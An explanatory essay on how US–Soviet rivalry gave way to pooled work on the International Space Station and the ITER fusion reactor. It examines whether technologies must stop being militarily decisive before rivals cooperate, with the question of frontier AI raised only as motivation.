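# How rival national programs became the International Space Station and ITER, and whether frontier AI could follow

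## The two projects and the national programs behind them

The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory orbiting the Earth, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. They are the two largest technical projects that the United States and Russia, rivals throughout the Cold War, build or run together. Both are examples of pooling, in which two or more states put money, hardware or staff into one project that none of them controls alone.

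One possible explanation for how rivals came to cooperate on the two projects is the decisiveness hypothesis, that rivals can pool work on a technology only after it has stopped deciding wars. If the hypothesis is right, it bears on whether rival states could ever pool work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Testing it on the two projects requires knowing what each side already had in about 1985, before either joint project existed, and how much of that later went into the common work.

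### What the space station is

A space station is a spacecraft that stays in orbit for years while crews come and go. It is used mainly for research that gravity hinders on the ground. The station and everything aboard fall around the Earth together, so liquids, flames and human bodies behave almost as if they had no weight, a condition called microgravity. *An Orbiting Laboratory*, a fact sheet from the US space agency NASA, describes the ISS as a place for research on industrial materials and medicine and for testing future technologies. Some of that testing concerns the station's own upkeep. For instance, recycling water aboard has cut the amount that cargo ships must bring by 65 percent, according to NASA's *Station Facts*.

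The ISS consists of pressurized modules, where people live and work, and a long metal truss that carries the solar panels. It measures 109 meters from end to end, weighs about 420 tonnes and has roughly the internal volume of a Boeing 747. No rocket could lift it whole, so astronauts and cosmonauts assembled it in orbit from pieces that arrived on 42 flights, 37 by the US space shuttle and five by Russian rockets. A crew of seven normally lives aboard, and the station has been occupied continuously since November 2000.

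Five space agencies representing 15 countries run the International Space Station. Russia's agency, Roscosmos, assembled the Russian segment at one end. That segment includes Zarya, the first module in orbit, and Zvezda, which holds life-support equipment. NASA and the European, Japanese and Canadian agencies assembled the American segment at the other end. It includes a European laboratory, Columbus, a Japanese one, Kibō, and a Canadian robotic arm that can move entire modules. In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos announced an agreement with the United States to operate the station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

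### What ITER is meant to show

Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Today's nuclear power plants instead split heavy nuclei. The easiest pair to fuse is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. Because nuclei repel each other, they fuse only when they collide at great speed, which requires a temperature of about 150 million °C. At that temperature, electrons separate from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma, a mix of charged particles. As ITER's *In a Few Lines* explains, the plasma must also be dense enough for collisions to be likely, and it must be held in place for long enough, since hot plasma tends to expand.

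No solid container can withstand such a plasma, but its particles are charged, so magnets can keep them away from the walls. This approach is called magnetic fusion. Its leading machine is the tokamak, which Soviet researchers first developed in the late 1950s. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by large magnetic coils. Operators let in a few grams of fuel gas, and a magnet at the center of the ring sets up a voltage that strips electrons from the atoms, turning the gas into plasma. The changing magnetic fields begin to heat the plasma, and external systems then supply the rest of the heat.

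The usual measure of success is the ratio of the fusion power that comes out to the heating power that goes into the plasma:

Q = fusion power ÷ external heating power

At Q = 1, or breakeven, fusion power equals heating power. According to ITER's *FAQs*, no magnetic fusion machine has reached breakeven. The European tokamak JET holds the record with a Q of 0.67, set in 1997 when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. ITER is designed to reach a Q of at least 10, producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 to 600 seconds at a time.

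Why 10? The reason lies in where the energy of each reaction goes. The neutron carries off about 80 percent and, having no charge, flies straight out through the magnetic field. The helium nucleus keeps the other 20 percent and stays in the plasma, where it warms the fuel around it. So a fifth of the fusion power comes back as heating, and the share of all heating that the plasma supplies for itself is

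self-heating share = (Q/5) ÷ (Q/5 + 1) = Q ÷ (Q + 5)

In JET's record shot, helium supplied about 12 percent of the plasma's heating. At Q = 5 the share reaches one half, the threshold for what physicists call a burning plasma. At Q = 10 the helium in ITER would supply 100 megawatts against 50 from outside, or two thirds. A power plant would have to run in this regime, which nobody has been able to study in a tokamak, and ITER is designed to make that possible. ITER will generate no electricity. Q also leaves out the power that the magnets, pumps and cooling plant consume, so a Q of 10 means much less than a tenfold gain for the site as a whole.

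Larger tokamaks hold their heat better, which is why ITER is so big and expensive. Its plasma will fill 830 cubic meters, about 35 times the volume in the largest Soviet tokamak of the 1980s. Seven members share the cost: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The European Union covers 45.6 percent of construction costs and each of the others about 9.1 percent. Members contribute nine tenths of the value in kind, as finished components or services instead of cash. The current schedule puts the first experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

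ITER uses only magnetic fusion, and the difference between this and another route, inertial fusion, matters for any argument about military use. Inertial fusion crushes a small fuel pellet, usually with lasers, so fast that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. Its physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs, and its developers worked on it mainly to simulate nuclear explosions, according to ITER. *Starpower* (1987), a survey of fusion by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, left out inertial fusion because that work came under the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces.

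### What each side had in 1985

The two superpowers had nearly opposite strengths in space. Soviet crews had been living on the Salyut series of stations since 1971, and a larger successor, Mir, was almost ready and would receive its first crew in 1986. The Soviet Union also planned a station to follow Mir, eventually named Mir-2, and by February 1985 engineers had finished the frame of its core module. Later plans added modules of 90 tonnes each and a long truss. Soviet engineers were developing a reusable shuttle, Buran, to visit the new station, but it had not yet flown.

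The United States had a working shuttle, first launched in 1981, but no space station for it to visit. The last crew had left Skylab, the only American station, in 1974. In his January 1984 State of the Union speech, President Ronald Reagan called on NASA to build a new station within a decade, as NASA's *History's Highest Stage* recounts, and he later named it Freedom. He invited allies to join. Canada, Japan and Europe accepted in principle between April and June 1985, according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of *Together in Orbit*, John Logsdon's history of the partnership. Canada was to provide robotics and Japan a laboratory. Europe's Columbus laboratory would also attach to Freedom, though its backers hoped it could grow into a separate European station.

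Freedom was already an international project, but the United States led it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station* reported that, under the agreement of September 1988, the United States would build most of the station and pay two thirds of the cost. Twenty shuttle flights were to carry it into orbit between 1995 and 1998, but no part of it ever flew under the name Freedom.

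Fusion had four large programs, which were much more alike than the two space programs were. Each had built or was building a tokamak, based on the Soviet design, that was large enough to bring plasma near reactor conditions. The United States had the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), Western Europe had the Joint European Torus (JET), and Japan had JT-60. The Soviet Union was still building T-15, a smaller substitute for a more ambitious machine. *Comparative Assessment of World Research Efforts on Magnetic Confinement Fusion* (Davidson, Hazeltine and colleagues, 1990), prepared for the US government, describes each program's progress and plans.

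| Program | Large tokamak | First operation | Next machine under study in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TFTR, at Princeton | 1982 | Compact Ignition Tokamak, for short pulses |
| Western Europe | JET, in England | 1983 | NET, an engineering test reactor |
| Japan | JT-60, at Naka | 1985 | FER, an engineering test reactor |
| Soviet Union | T-15, in Moscow | late 1988 | OTR, an engineering test reactor |

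An engineering test reactor, which is roughly what ITER became, produces large amounts of fusion power and tests the equipment of a power plant. Davidson and colleagues, six American fusion scientists, thought the four programs were about equal overall. They ranked the Soviet program weakest in most areas, strong in theory but short of money and poorly supported by industry, and they expected Europe and Japan to overtake the United States within a few years. Some gloom was to be expected from scientists describing their own field's funding problem, but the budget figures support them. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that by 1987 US spending on magnetic fusion had fallen, after inflation, to about half its level of a decade earlier. The office also expected the existing tokamaks to reach breakeven by 1990, which turned out to be much too optimistic.

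### A merger and an addition

The two projects then took different paths. In 1993 the American and Russian governments agreed to build one station together, and the ISS combined hardware and designs from their two planned stations, Freedom and Mir-2. The module frame that Soviet engineers had finished in 1985 became Zvezda, and the European and Japanese laboratories planned for Freedom became part of the ISS. After Russia brought Mir down in 2001, neither country had another station to send a crew to.

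ITER was a new machine, and the national fusion programs continued alongside it. TFTR, JET and JT-60 kept running while the joint team worked on the design, and ITER says its members still "run domestic fusion programs at home". The US Department of Energy published its own fusion roadmap in June 2026. China set up a consortium in 2024 to build an industrial prototype reactor. Britain, which had taken part through Europe's nuclear agency Euratom, decided in 2023 not to rejoin and to pursue a domestic strategy. It already had a research program to rely on. American planners had wanted national programs to continue from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1987 that collaboration "cannot substitute for a strong domestic research program", because a country that let its own laboratories decline would lose both its reason to collaborate and its ability to do it well.

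Friendly governments in Western Europe had already tried the arrangement that ITER later extended to rivals. In 1973 they decided to build JET jointly, on a scale that no single country was prepared to pay for, while the main participants kept strong tokamak programs of their own.

However, nobody ever built NET, FER or OTR. Davidson and colleagues expected Europe to authorize NET in about 1995 if ITER was not moving toward construction by then, and they thought Japan would probably go ahead with FER if ITER failed. So ITER probably replaced some national plans, and for that one step it looks more like a merger than the phrase "beside national programs" suggests. The members gave up a set of designs but kept their laboratories, staff and working machines.

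This affects how much evidence each case provides about the decisiveness hypothesis. A partner that left the ISS would lose its only station, or at least its half of one, and would need years to replace it. A partner that left ITER would lose its place in the field's largest experiment but keep nearly everything else. Joining the station therefore required more trust, which makes the ISS the more demanding test of what rivals will do once a technology matters less for war. ITER is evidence for the weaker claim that rivals will share one expensive machine when each can carry on without it.

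### Timeline, 1958–2026

Most of the dates for spaceflight follow NASA, and most of those for fusion follow ITER's *History* and ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*.

- **1958:** The United States declassifies its magnetic fusion research.
- **1958, October:** NASA begins operating.
- **1968:** Soviet scientists announce a breakthrough with the tokamak.
- **1971:** The Soviet Union launches Salyut 1, the first space station.
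- **1973:** Nixon and Brezhnev agree to cooperate on fusion.
- **1975, July:** An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft dock in orbit.
- **1982:** TFTR starts up in the United States.
- **1983:** JET starts up in England.
- **1984, January:** Reagan calls for a permanent American space station.
- **1985, April–June:** Canada, Japan and Europe agree in principle to join the American station.
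- **1985:** JT-60 starts up in Japan.
- **1985, November:** Reagan and Gorbachev endorse joint fusion research at their Geneva summit.
- **1986:** The first crew boards Mir.
- **1988:** Conceptual design work on ITER begins.
- **1988, September:** The United States and 11 other nations sign the Freedom agreement.
- **1988, November:** Buran makes its only flight, without a crew.
- **1988, late:** T-15 produces its first plasma.
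- **1991, December:** The Soviet Union dissolves.
- **1993, September:** The United States and Russia announce plans for a joint station.
- **1994–1998:** American shuttles and Russian crews fly together in the Shuttle–Mir program.
- **1998, November:** Russia launches Zarya, the first module of the ISS.
- **Late 1990s:** The United States leaves ITER.
- **2000, November:** The first resident crew boards the ISS.
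- **2001:** The ITER members approve the final design.
- **2003:** China and South Korea join ITER, and the United States returns.
- **2005:** India joins ITER, and the members choose the French site.
- **2006, November:** The seven members sign the ITER Agreement.
- **2010:** Construction of ITER's buildings begins.
- **2020:** Assembly of the ITER machine begins.
- **2024, November:** The ITER Council reviews a new schedule with deuterium–tritium operation in 2039.
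- **2026, July:** Roscosmos announces the agreement to operate the ISS through 2030.

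## What it means for a technology to stop being militarily decisive

A fair test of the decisiveness hypothesis on the space station and ITER requires a way to judge how much a technology mattered for war without looking at whether the rivals cooperated on it. If a technology counts as "no longer decisive" whenever rivals share it, the hypothesis is true by definition and explains nothing.

### The terms

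In pooling, states commit resources to one shared project. Two other forms of cooperation are weaker. In an exchange of results, each side runs its own experiments and tells the other what it found. In joint design, engineers from several states design a machine that nobody has yet agreed to build. ITER's design phase, which began in 1988, is hard to classify because rival states put staff into it. It counts as joint design because a government that quit could have taken the drawings home and lost very little. Pooling began when the members committed to supplying parts of a single machine.

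Military decisiveness, or D, is how much a state would lose in war or in bargaining if its rival mastered a technology first or better. An important technology can have a low D. No modern army can fight without trucks, for example, but an army whose enemy has slightly better trucks is in little extra danger. The definition includes bargaining because a weapon can settle a dispute without a war. Outsiders can estimate D from how much armed forces spend on a technology, whether governments keep it secret and how tightly they control its export.

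A technology is dual use if it has both civil and military uses, but knowing this is very little help to a government deciding whether it can safely share the technology. Trucks are dual use without being militarily decisive. Nuclear explosives are decisive, but they are dual use too, since the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred of them for civil purposes such as sealing burning gas wells and hollowing out underground storage. The civil device is practically the same object as the bomb, so no rival could have joined the civil work without learning about the weapon.

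Rivalry, or r, is how likely a state thinks a partner is to use its gains against it. Allies that compete in business are the awkward cases. In the late 1980s the United States and Japan agreed to develop the FS-X fighter together. *Partners and rivals* (Tucker, 1991), a study of why competitors collaborate on advanced technology, cites a *Business Week* article about whether Americans were giving Japan the blueprints for a world-class aircraft industry. This was a fear of lost sales, and r covers only war and coercion, so r between the two countries was close to zero. Any business the United States expected to lose is instead subtracted from what the project saved.

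Leakage, or t, is the share of militarily useful know-how that a partner gains through the joint project and would not have gained otherwise. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. A joint US-Soviet project in 1950 that revealed only that design would therefore have had leakage of about zero, even though D was enormous. Leakage also includes know-how that nobody shares deliberately, such as what engineers learn by watching their counterparts track down a fault.

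### A strong form and a weak form

The hypothesis so far has been that fading is necessary for rivals to pool work. One clear case of rivals pooling work on a technology that still decided wars would refute this strong form. The weak form is only that fading helps, so that rivals pool work more often, or more deeply, on technologies that matter less for war. Refuting it would take a comparison across many technologies, because two projects can only make it look more or less plausible.

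Neither form of the claim implies that rivals will merge their programs whenever a technology stops being militarily decisive. High-speed trains have little bearing on war, but rivals still develop them separately because no train is expensive enough for a government to put up with a foreign partner's delays and quarrels in order to share the cost. Both forms apply only to rivals, so the weapons that allies fairly often build together are not counterexamples.

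### Why a partner's gain could be a threat

The reasoning behind the hypothesis comes from a debate among international relations scholars that peaked in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They disagreed about how much states can cooperate under anarchy, their term for the absence of any authority above states to enforce agreements.

Liberal institutionalists were fairly optimistic about cooperation. They thought that states mostly pursue absolute gains, meaning whatever leaves them better off than before, and that the main obstacle is cheating. They usually modeled this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. With the payoffs that *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses to explain the debate to students, players who betray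 each other for three rounds lose 15 points each, while players who cooperate in all three lose only 3. International institutions could help states reach the better outcome by making cheating easier to spot and punish.

Realists replied that cheating was only half of the problem. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states also worry about relative gains, or how much more a partner gets out of an agreement than they do, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction with an agreement roughly as

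U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose that a state gains 3 and its partner gains 5. If k is 0.5, then U is 2 and the state accepts. If k is 2, then U is −1 and the state refuses a deal that would have made it richer. In a passage that the political scientist Lieshout quotes, Grieco concluded that a state whose partners are gaining more "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment".

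Everything then depends on what determines k. Grieco listed five conditions that raise it, which Tucker summarizes:

- the partner is a long-term adversary
- the issue is security, not economics
- the state's own relative power is declining
- gains in the area convert easily into new capabilities in that same area
- those capabilities transfer easily to other areas

The first condition is close to r. The second, fourth and fifth together are close to D, since they describe a technology whose benefits are easily converted into power. Only the third has no counterpart among the terms above. It matters for the history because the Soviet Union was a declining power for much of the time the two projects were taking shape, which, on Grieco's account, should have made Moscow warier of cooperation.

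### Powell's argument

There is something unsatisfying about k. If a state cooperates, one can say that its k was low, and if it refuses, that its k was high. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, dealt with this by moving the explanation from what states want to what constrains them. The states in his game-theoretic model care only about their own gains, as liberals assumed. They can still end up behaving as realists expected, for the following reasons:

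1. Two states could both gain from cooperating, but one of them would gain more.
2. The state that gains more can turn its advantage into military strength.
3. Nobody can hold it to a promise not to use that strength.
4. If fighting is cheap enough compared with what it could win, it will later attack, or demand concessions under threat of attack.
5. The other state sees this coming, weighs its gain now against its loss later, and refuses to cooperate if the loss is bigger.
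6. If fighting is too expensive, the threat in step 4 disappears, and the same state accepts the same lopsided deal.

A game simpler than Powell's, with invented numbers, illustrates this. States A and B are equally strong and have split a disputed territory worth 100, so each holds 50. A joint project would give A a benefit of 2 and B a benefit of 6. It would also give B extra know-how that raises its chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 percent. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 5. After the project, B can expect 60 − 5 = 55 from fighting, which is more than the 50 it holds, so it will accept no less than 55, which leaves A with at most 45. A would lose at least 5 from the territory to gain 2 from the project, so it declines. Both states miss out on the project's benefits, even though neither cares about the other's gains for their own sake.

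Suppose the cost of war rises to 20, while the project and the states' preferences stay the same. B can then expect only 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, so it has no credible threat, and A joins.

A small gain for the rival may also be harmless. Powell (1996) argued that the danger of war depends on how far the current division of the disputed benefits differs from the balance of power between the states. When the difference is small, the gains from force don't cover the costs of fighting. In the example, if the project raised B's chance of winning only to 54 percent and war cost 5, B could expect 49 from fighting and would not attack A.

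By the 1960s, nuclear weapons had made war between the superpowers ruinous for both, which by Powell's logic should have left them considerable room to cooperate. The exceptions would be technologies that threatened to make war less ruinous for one side, such as missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's forces before they could launch. On this view, a technology is decisive between nuclear powers mainly if it could undermine their ability to retaliate, and many technologies with obvious military uses, such as trucks, could not.

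Later writing has mostly kept Powell's framing of the problem. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on his work to argue that the whole debate confused causes with effects, because a state's level of concern about relative gains depends on its security environment and so needs explaining itself. The same post points out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a flawed model of rival states because it always gives players another round after a betrayal, even though a real state can end the game by destroying its rival.

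### How far the worry reaches

Several scholars thought that relative gains mattered much less than realists supposed, in part because of the number of states involved. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, used a formal model to show that the problem is serious between two states but shrinks quickly as more take part. Roughly, a state with many competitors does worse by sitting out a useful project just because one member would gain more from it, since it would then fall behind all of the members. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on them.

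This dispute matters less for the two projects than their many partners today might suggest, because the relevant security competition in 1985 was between two superpowers. Snidal himself found that relative gains impede cooperation in that situation, so the decisiveness hypothesis is more likely to hold there than anywhere else.

A different objection is that states can defend themselves. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* sets out the usual realist argument that trade creates wealth, governments can spend wealth on schools or weapons, and a state facing a very unequal deal may therefore prefer no trade at all. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, replied that the disadvantaged state can buy weapons too. Suppose the earlier gains of 2 for A and 6 for B are now money. If B spends a tenth of its gain on arms, A can match the 0.6 and still keep 1.4. A is worse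 off only if B spends more than a third of its gain. States rarely spend that much of an economic gain on their armed forces, and Morrow concluded that relative gains should not block trade even between rivals.

This seems right about trade, and it helps explain why the hypothesis is about technology. A state has to turn money into weapons before its wealth becomes a threat, and the other side can respond in the meantime. But know-how from a joint missile project may already be the military advantage. A partner that has learned to make its missiles more accurate doesn't have to cut spending on schools to get that advantage, and the other state may have no quick way to make up what it has lost. So the worry about relative gains should be strongest where D and t are high, and weak or absent for ordinary commerce.

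Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, also expected relative gains to do little harm to economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because economic conflict can itself make a threat worse. Similarly, a state that refuses a partner in a joint project because it might become hostile gives it one more reason to become so, which means that r depends partly on governments' own decisions.

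### An inequality, with invented numbers

The inequality below is an illustrative aid for keeping these terms apart, and it comes from none of the works above. A state pools when

S + N > r × t × D

S is the money and time the project saves the state compared with working alone, minus the trouble of working with foreigners. N is any security benefit of including the partner, such as keeping its engineers busy on civil work. The right-hand side is the expected security loss, which is the chance that the partner turns its gains against the state, times the share of useful know-how it picks up, times the damage it would do if it fully mastered the technology.

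Suppose that S is 8 and N is 2, in billions of dollars, so the state pools if the expected loss is below 10.

| Situation | r | t | D | Expected loss | Does the state pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals, decisive technology | 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 20 | No |
| The technology matters less for war | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80 | 8 | Yes |
| The rivalry eases | 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 | 8 | Yes |
| The partner learns less | 0.5 | 0.08 | 200 | 8 | Yes |
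| Close allies, very decisive technology | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 8 | Yes |

A fall in r or t has exactly the same effect as a fall in D. This is a problem for the strong form of the hypothesis, because it seems rivals could in principle pool work on a decisive technology if they kept leakage very low. Its defenders would have to argue that t can't fall far enough in practice, perhaps because engineers who build something together inevitably learn from each other. D can also be so large that no realistic t is safe. With r at 0.5 and D at 10,000, leakage would have to stay below 0.2 percent.

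The last row describes something that happens. Tucker tested his model on two attempts by France and West Germany to build military aircraft together. They completed the Alpha Jet, a trainer and light attack plane. Talks on a European fighter failed in 1985, when France left to build its own. Combat aircraft plainly mattered for war in both cases, and r between the two allies was tiny in both, so neither fear of attack nor a change in D can explain the different results. Tucker's explanation was industrial position. He wrote the stronger partner's net payoff as

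y = κx − αeˣ

where x is the weaker partner's ability as a fraction of the stronger one's, κ is the benefit of collaborating, and α is the stronger partner's sensitivity to losing its lead. The payoff peaks at x = ln(κ/α). If κ is twice α, the best partner is about 69 percent as capable, and if κ is only 1.5 times α, about 41 percent. A firm or state that worries more about its lead therefore prefers a weaker partner, and near equals find collaboration hard unless one compensates the other. Germany was much closer to France's level by the time of the fighter.

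Two cases are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but the idea is relevant to fusion, where Davidson and colleagues judged the world's four programs to be about equal. Under Tucker's model, partners that close in ability would cooperate easily only if none of them was very worried about losing its lead.

The inequality omits some things that matter in practice. It has to hold for each partner separately, and partners' savings and fears may differ widely. It treats the expected loss as rising smoothly with leakage, whereas in Powell's argument a shift in power does no harm until it is big enough to make a threat credible. Its terms are also correlated. For example, N is probably largest when the partner is dangerous enough to be worth tying in, which is also when r is high.

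### Four ways for decisiveness to fade

D can fall for several different reasons, and the reason affects who can safely share the technology and how easily D could rise again.

Sometimes governments fund research partly in the hope of a military use, but no weapon comes of it. Magnetic fusion is the most relevant example for ITER. Weather control is another. American aircraft seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to try to wash out the roads with rain, but the seeding had no clear effect on the war. When a technology loses its military importance this way, the loss tends to last, though a later discovery could reverse it.

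A technology that works as a weapon can also stop being decisive when another system takes over its military task. German airships bombed London in 1915, but airplanes soon replaced them because they could do the same job with less risk of catching fire. Crewed military space stations lost their role in much the same way once uncrewed satellites could take reconnaissance photographs. This loss of importance depends on the replacement continuing to work. If an enemy found a way to blind the satellites, crewed stations might matter again.

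Saturation, by contrast, occurs when both sides reach a level where more capability adds little. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded, but it barely changed the military balance because each side was already on its way to being able to destroy the other with smaller bombs. But D falls only between the states that have reached this level. A country with no nuclear weapons would still gain enormously from mastering them, and its neighbors would have an enormous amount to lose. So saturation might let two leading powers work together while giving both a strong reason to keep everyone else out.

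Finally, the civil part of a technology can separate from the military part. The pressurized-water reactor, now the most common type in nuclear power stations, was developed largely for American submarines. Civil versions then grew far larger and used fuel enriched far too little for a bomb, while the compact, quiet reactors in submarines stayed secret. Countries now trade civil reactors openly. The part of the technology that states share has become less militarily decisive, although the military branch is as decisive as ever.

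Separation is different from low leakage. If the physics and engineering of the two branches have diverged, an engineer could learn everything about the civil branch and still know little of use for the weapon, so D is low. If the branches are still close and only physical security and export rules keep them apart, D is high and t is low. This matters when trust breaks down, because governments can lift those restrictions and spies can get around them, but a power station's reactor still won't fit into a submarine.

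The end of a rivalry is a different kind of change from these. When two states stop expecting to fight, r falls, but the technology remains as dangerous as before. A rivalry can easily end at the same time as a technology stops being decisive, and cooperation that diplomacy produced may then be counted as evidence for the hypothesis. This is a particular problem for the space station, because the United States and Russia agreed to build it less than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

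### What the hypothesis predicts

If D is what holds rivals back, some fairly specific things should follow.

- **Timing:** D should fall before rivals pool work, and they should be willing to pool even while r is high. Exchange of results should come earlier than pooling, since less leaks that way. If pooling instead follows closely on a thaw in relations, with no recent change in D, the thaw is the better explanation.
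- **Civil and military branches:** Within one field, the same rivals should pool work on the civil branch and keep the military branch to themselves.
- **Reversal:** If a technology becomes decisive again, partners should leave, decline to renew or cut back what they share, as Grieco expected of states that see a partner gaining on them. If only the rivalry returns and D stays low, the project should survive.

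The prediction about branches probably offers the cleanest test. Comparing two branches of a field at the same date holds r constant, because the states and their fears of each other are the same in both. Any difference in how much the states share must then come from differences between the branches, such as in D, t or the possible savings. Tests of timing can't hold r constant, because relations between the superpowers changed almost every year.

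A return to worse relations can also help separate the two explanations. Suppose that D has fallen to 10 and t is 0.2. If r then jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected loss rises from 0.4 to 1.8, still far below the 10 that the project is worth. But if D had stayed at 200 and only better relations had made the project possible, the same jump would raise the expected loss from 8 to 36, and the partners should want to leave. A project's survival is weaker evidence that D fell than this example suggests, because leaving something the partners have built together is harder than declining to join would have been, particularly on the space station.

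## Fusion from secret research to a joint reactor

Magnetic fusion suits a test of timing because the research went from secret to open at a fairly clear point. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain treated it as a military secret until the late 1950s, then published it in 1958. If military decisiveness (D) was what held rivals back, they should have been able to pool work on fusion from about then, even in the tense years of the Cold War. They did begin to exchange results almost immediately. But the United States and the Soviet Union didn't endorse a joint project until 1985, 27 years later, and no group of states committed to building a reactor until 2006.

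### Why fusion was secret

A working fusion reactor would release many neutrons, which can be used to make material for nuclear weapons. Uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, turns into plutonium after absorbing a neutron, and lithium yields tritium, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this was partly why fusion interested the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the weapons program and civil reactor research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept data on the production of such materials secret unless the government took specific steps to release it, so the law covered fusion reactors before anyone knew how to build one.

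Fusion research also came from the same people and places as the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm outlined the idea behind the tokamak in 1950, while they were designing the Soviet bomb. At Princeton, a secret project called Matterhorn had one section for bomb calculations and another for a magnetic fusion device that the astronomer Lyman Spitzer had invented. Spitzer took up the problem after Argentina's president, Juan Perón, falsely announced that his country had achieved fusion in a laboratory, according to the official who later ran American fusion diplomacy (Degitz 2015, *Michael Roberts*).

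The Atomic Energy Commission at first thought that about $1 million over three or four years would be enough to learn whether a magnetic field could hold a hot plasma. But its fusion program grew from 8 people in 1952 to more than 200 in 1956, and the program's annual budget reached $7 million. Machines of the 1950s still heated their plasmas to only about a hundredth of the necessary temperature, and by the usual measure their confinement fell short by a factor of about 10,000. The military use that had justified secrecy was still hypothetical.

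### Harwell and Geneva

The Soviet Union was the first to discuss its fusion research openly. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, accompanied Nikita Khrushchev on a state visit to Britain and gave a lecture at Harwell, the main British nuclear laboratory. He described experiments in which Soviet physicists sent very large pulses of current through a gas to squeeze and heat it. He also warned that the neutrons they had detected did not come from a true thermonuclear reaction. Some people in his British audience were secretly doing much the same experiments and running into similar problems.

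American declassification took another two years. Some US scientists wanted to delay it because they expected to succeed soon and wanted to keep their lead. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, supporters of openness answered military concerns by pointing out that the United States had already published the fission technology it used to make bomb material, so it made little sense to hide a technology that might one day do the same job. The three countries presented their work in September 1958 at the second United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. The presentations showed that all three had reached about the same level by similar routes.

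The comparison with fission is good evidence that D had fallen, which declassification alone can't prove. Fusion neutrons could still be used to make weapons material. As late as 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the operator of a fusion reactor could do this by placing other substances inside it. A decade later, *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology urging American participation in ITER, still listed tritium production among the possible uses of a machine based on ITER's technology. But fission reactors already made plutonium and tritium reliably, so a country that mastered fusion first would have gained little that its rival lacked. D was therefore low by about 1958, mainly because fission already filled the military role.

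### The thermometer from Britain

The benefit of exchanging results was clearest in 1969. Physicists measure plasma temperature in electron volts, each equal to about 11,600 °C. By 1968 the best magnetic machines had reached only about 100 electron volts, while a power reactor needs about 10,000. Then Soviet scientists from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, led by Lev Artsimovich, announced that their T-3 tokamak had heated the nuclei in its plasma to 500 electron volts and the electrons to 1,000. The product of density and confinement time, a measure of how well a machine holds its plasma, was also ten times the previous best.

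Many American scientists doubted the figures. The Soviet team had inferred the temperature from the plasma's effect on the magnetic field, and a small number of very fast electrons could have made the reading too high. Early in 1969 Artsimovich invited a British team from the Culham laboratory to bring its own instruments and measure T-3. The team shone a powerful laser through the plasma. Moving electrons shift the color of the light they scatter, so the spread of colors gives their temperature directly. The British found electron temperatures of up to about 1,000 electron volts, or more than 11 million °C. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, T-3 performed even better than the Soviet scientists had claimed.

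The timing supports the decisiveness hypothesis. Soviet tanks had entered Prague in August 1968, so rivalry (r) was hardly low, yet within a year Western scientists were working at the institute where the Soviet bomb program had begun. The Soviet Union was also sharing technology in which it led. Artsimovich later traveled to the United States, where the Soviet side "coached the teams which built the first U.S. tokamaks", according to a 1983 Energy Department assessment in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* papers. The Soviet government would not have allowed this if it had thought the tokamak might decide a war.

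Shortly before the British reported, Princeton had decided to convert its main machine into a tokamak, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory already had money for one. After the British published, American laboratories started three more. The US magnetic fusion budget grew more than tenfold between 1972 and 1979, although the oil crisis probably contributed more to this growth than T-3 did.

### Exchanges, INTOR and Afghanistan

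In 1973 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on atomic energy that made the fusion exchanges more regular. At the peak, in 1976, American fusion scientists spent 191 person-weeks in the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists spent 142 in the United States. By 1979 the American figure had fallen to 33. It fell because American officials had concluded that there was less left to learn, not because of politics.

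In 1978, at Soviet suggestion, the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan began a more ambitious effort, the International Tokamak Reactor study (INTOR), under the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. They wanted to work out what the next large tokamak should look like. Each team worked at home on the same questions, and the teams met two or three times a year to compare answers. The collaboration was loose, with no common full-time staff and no deadline.

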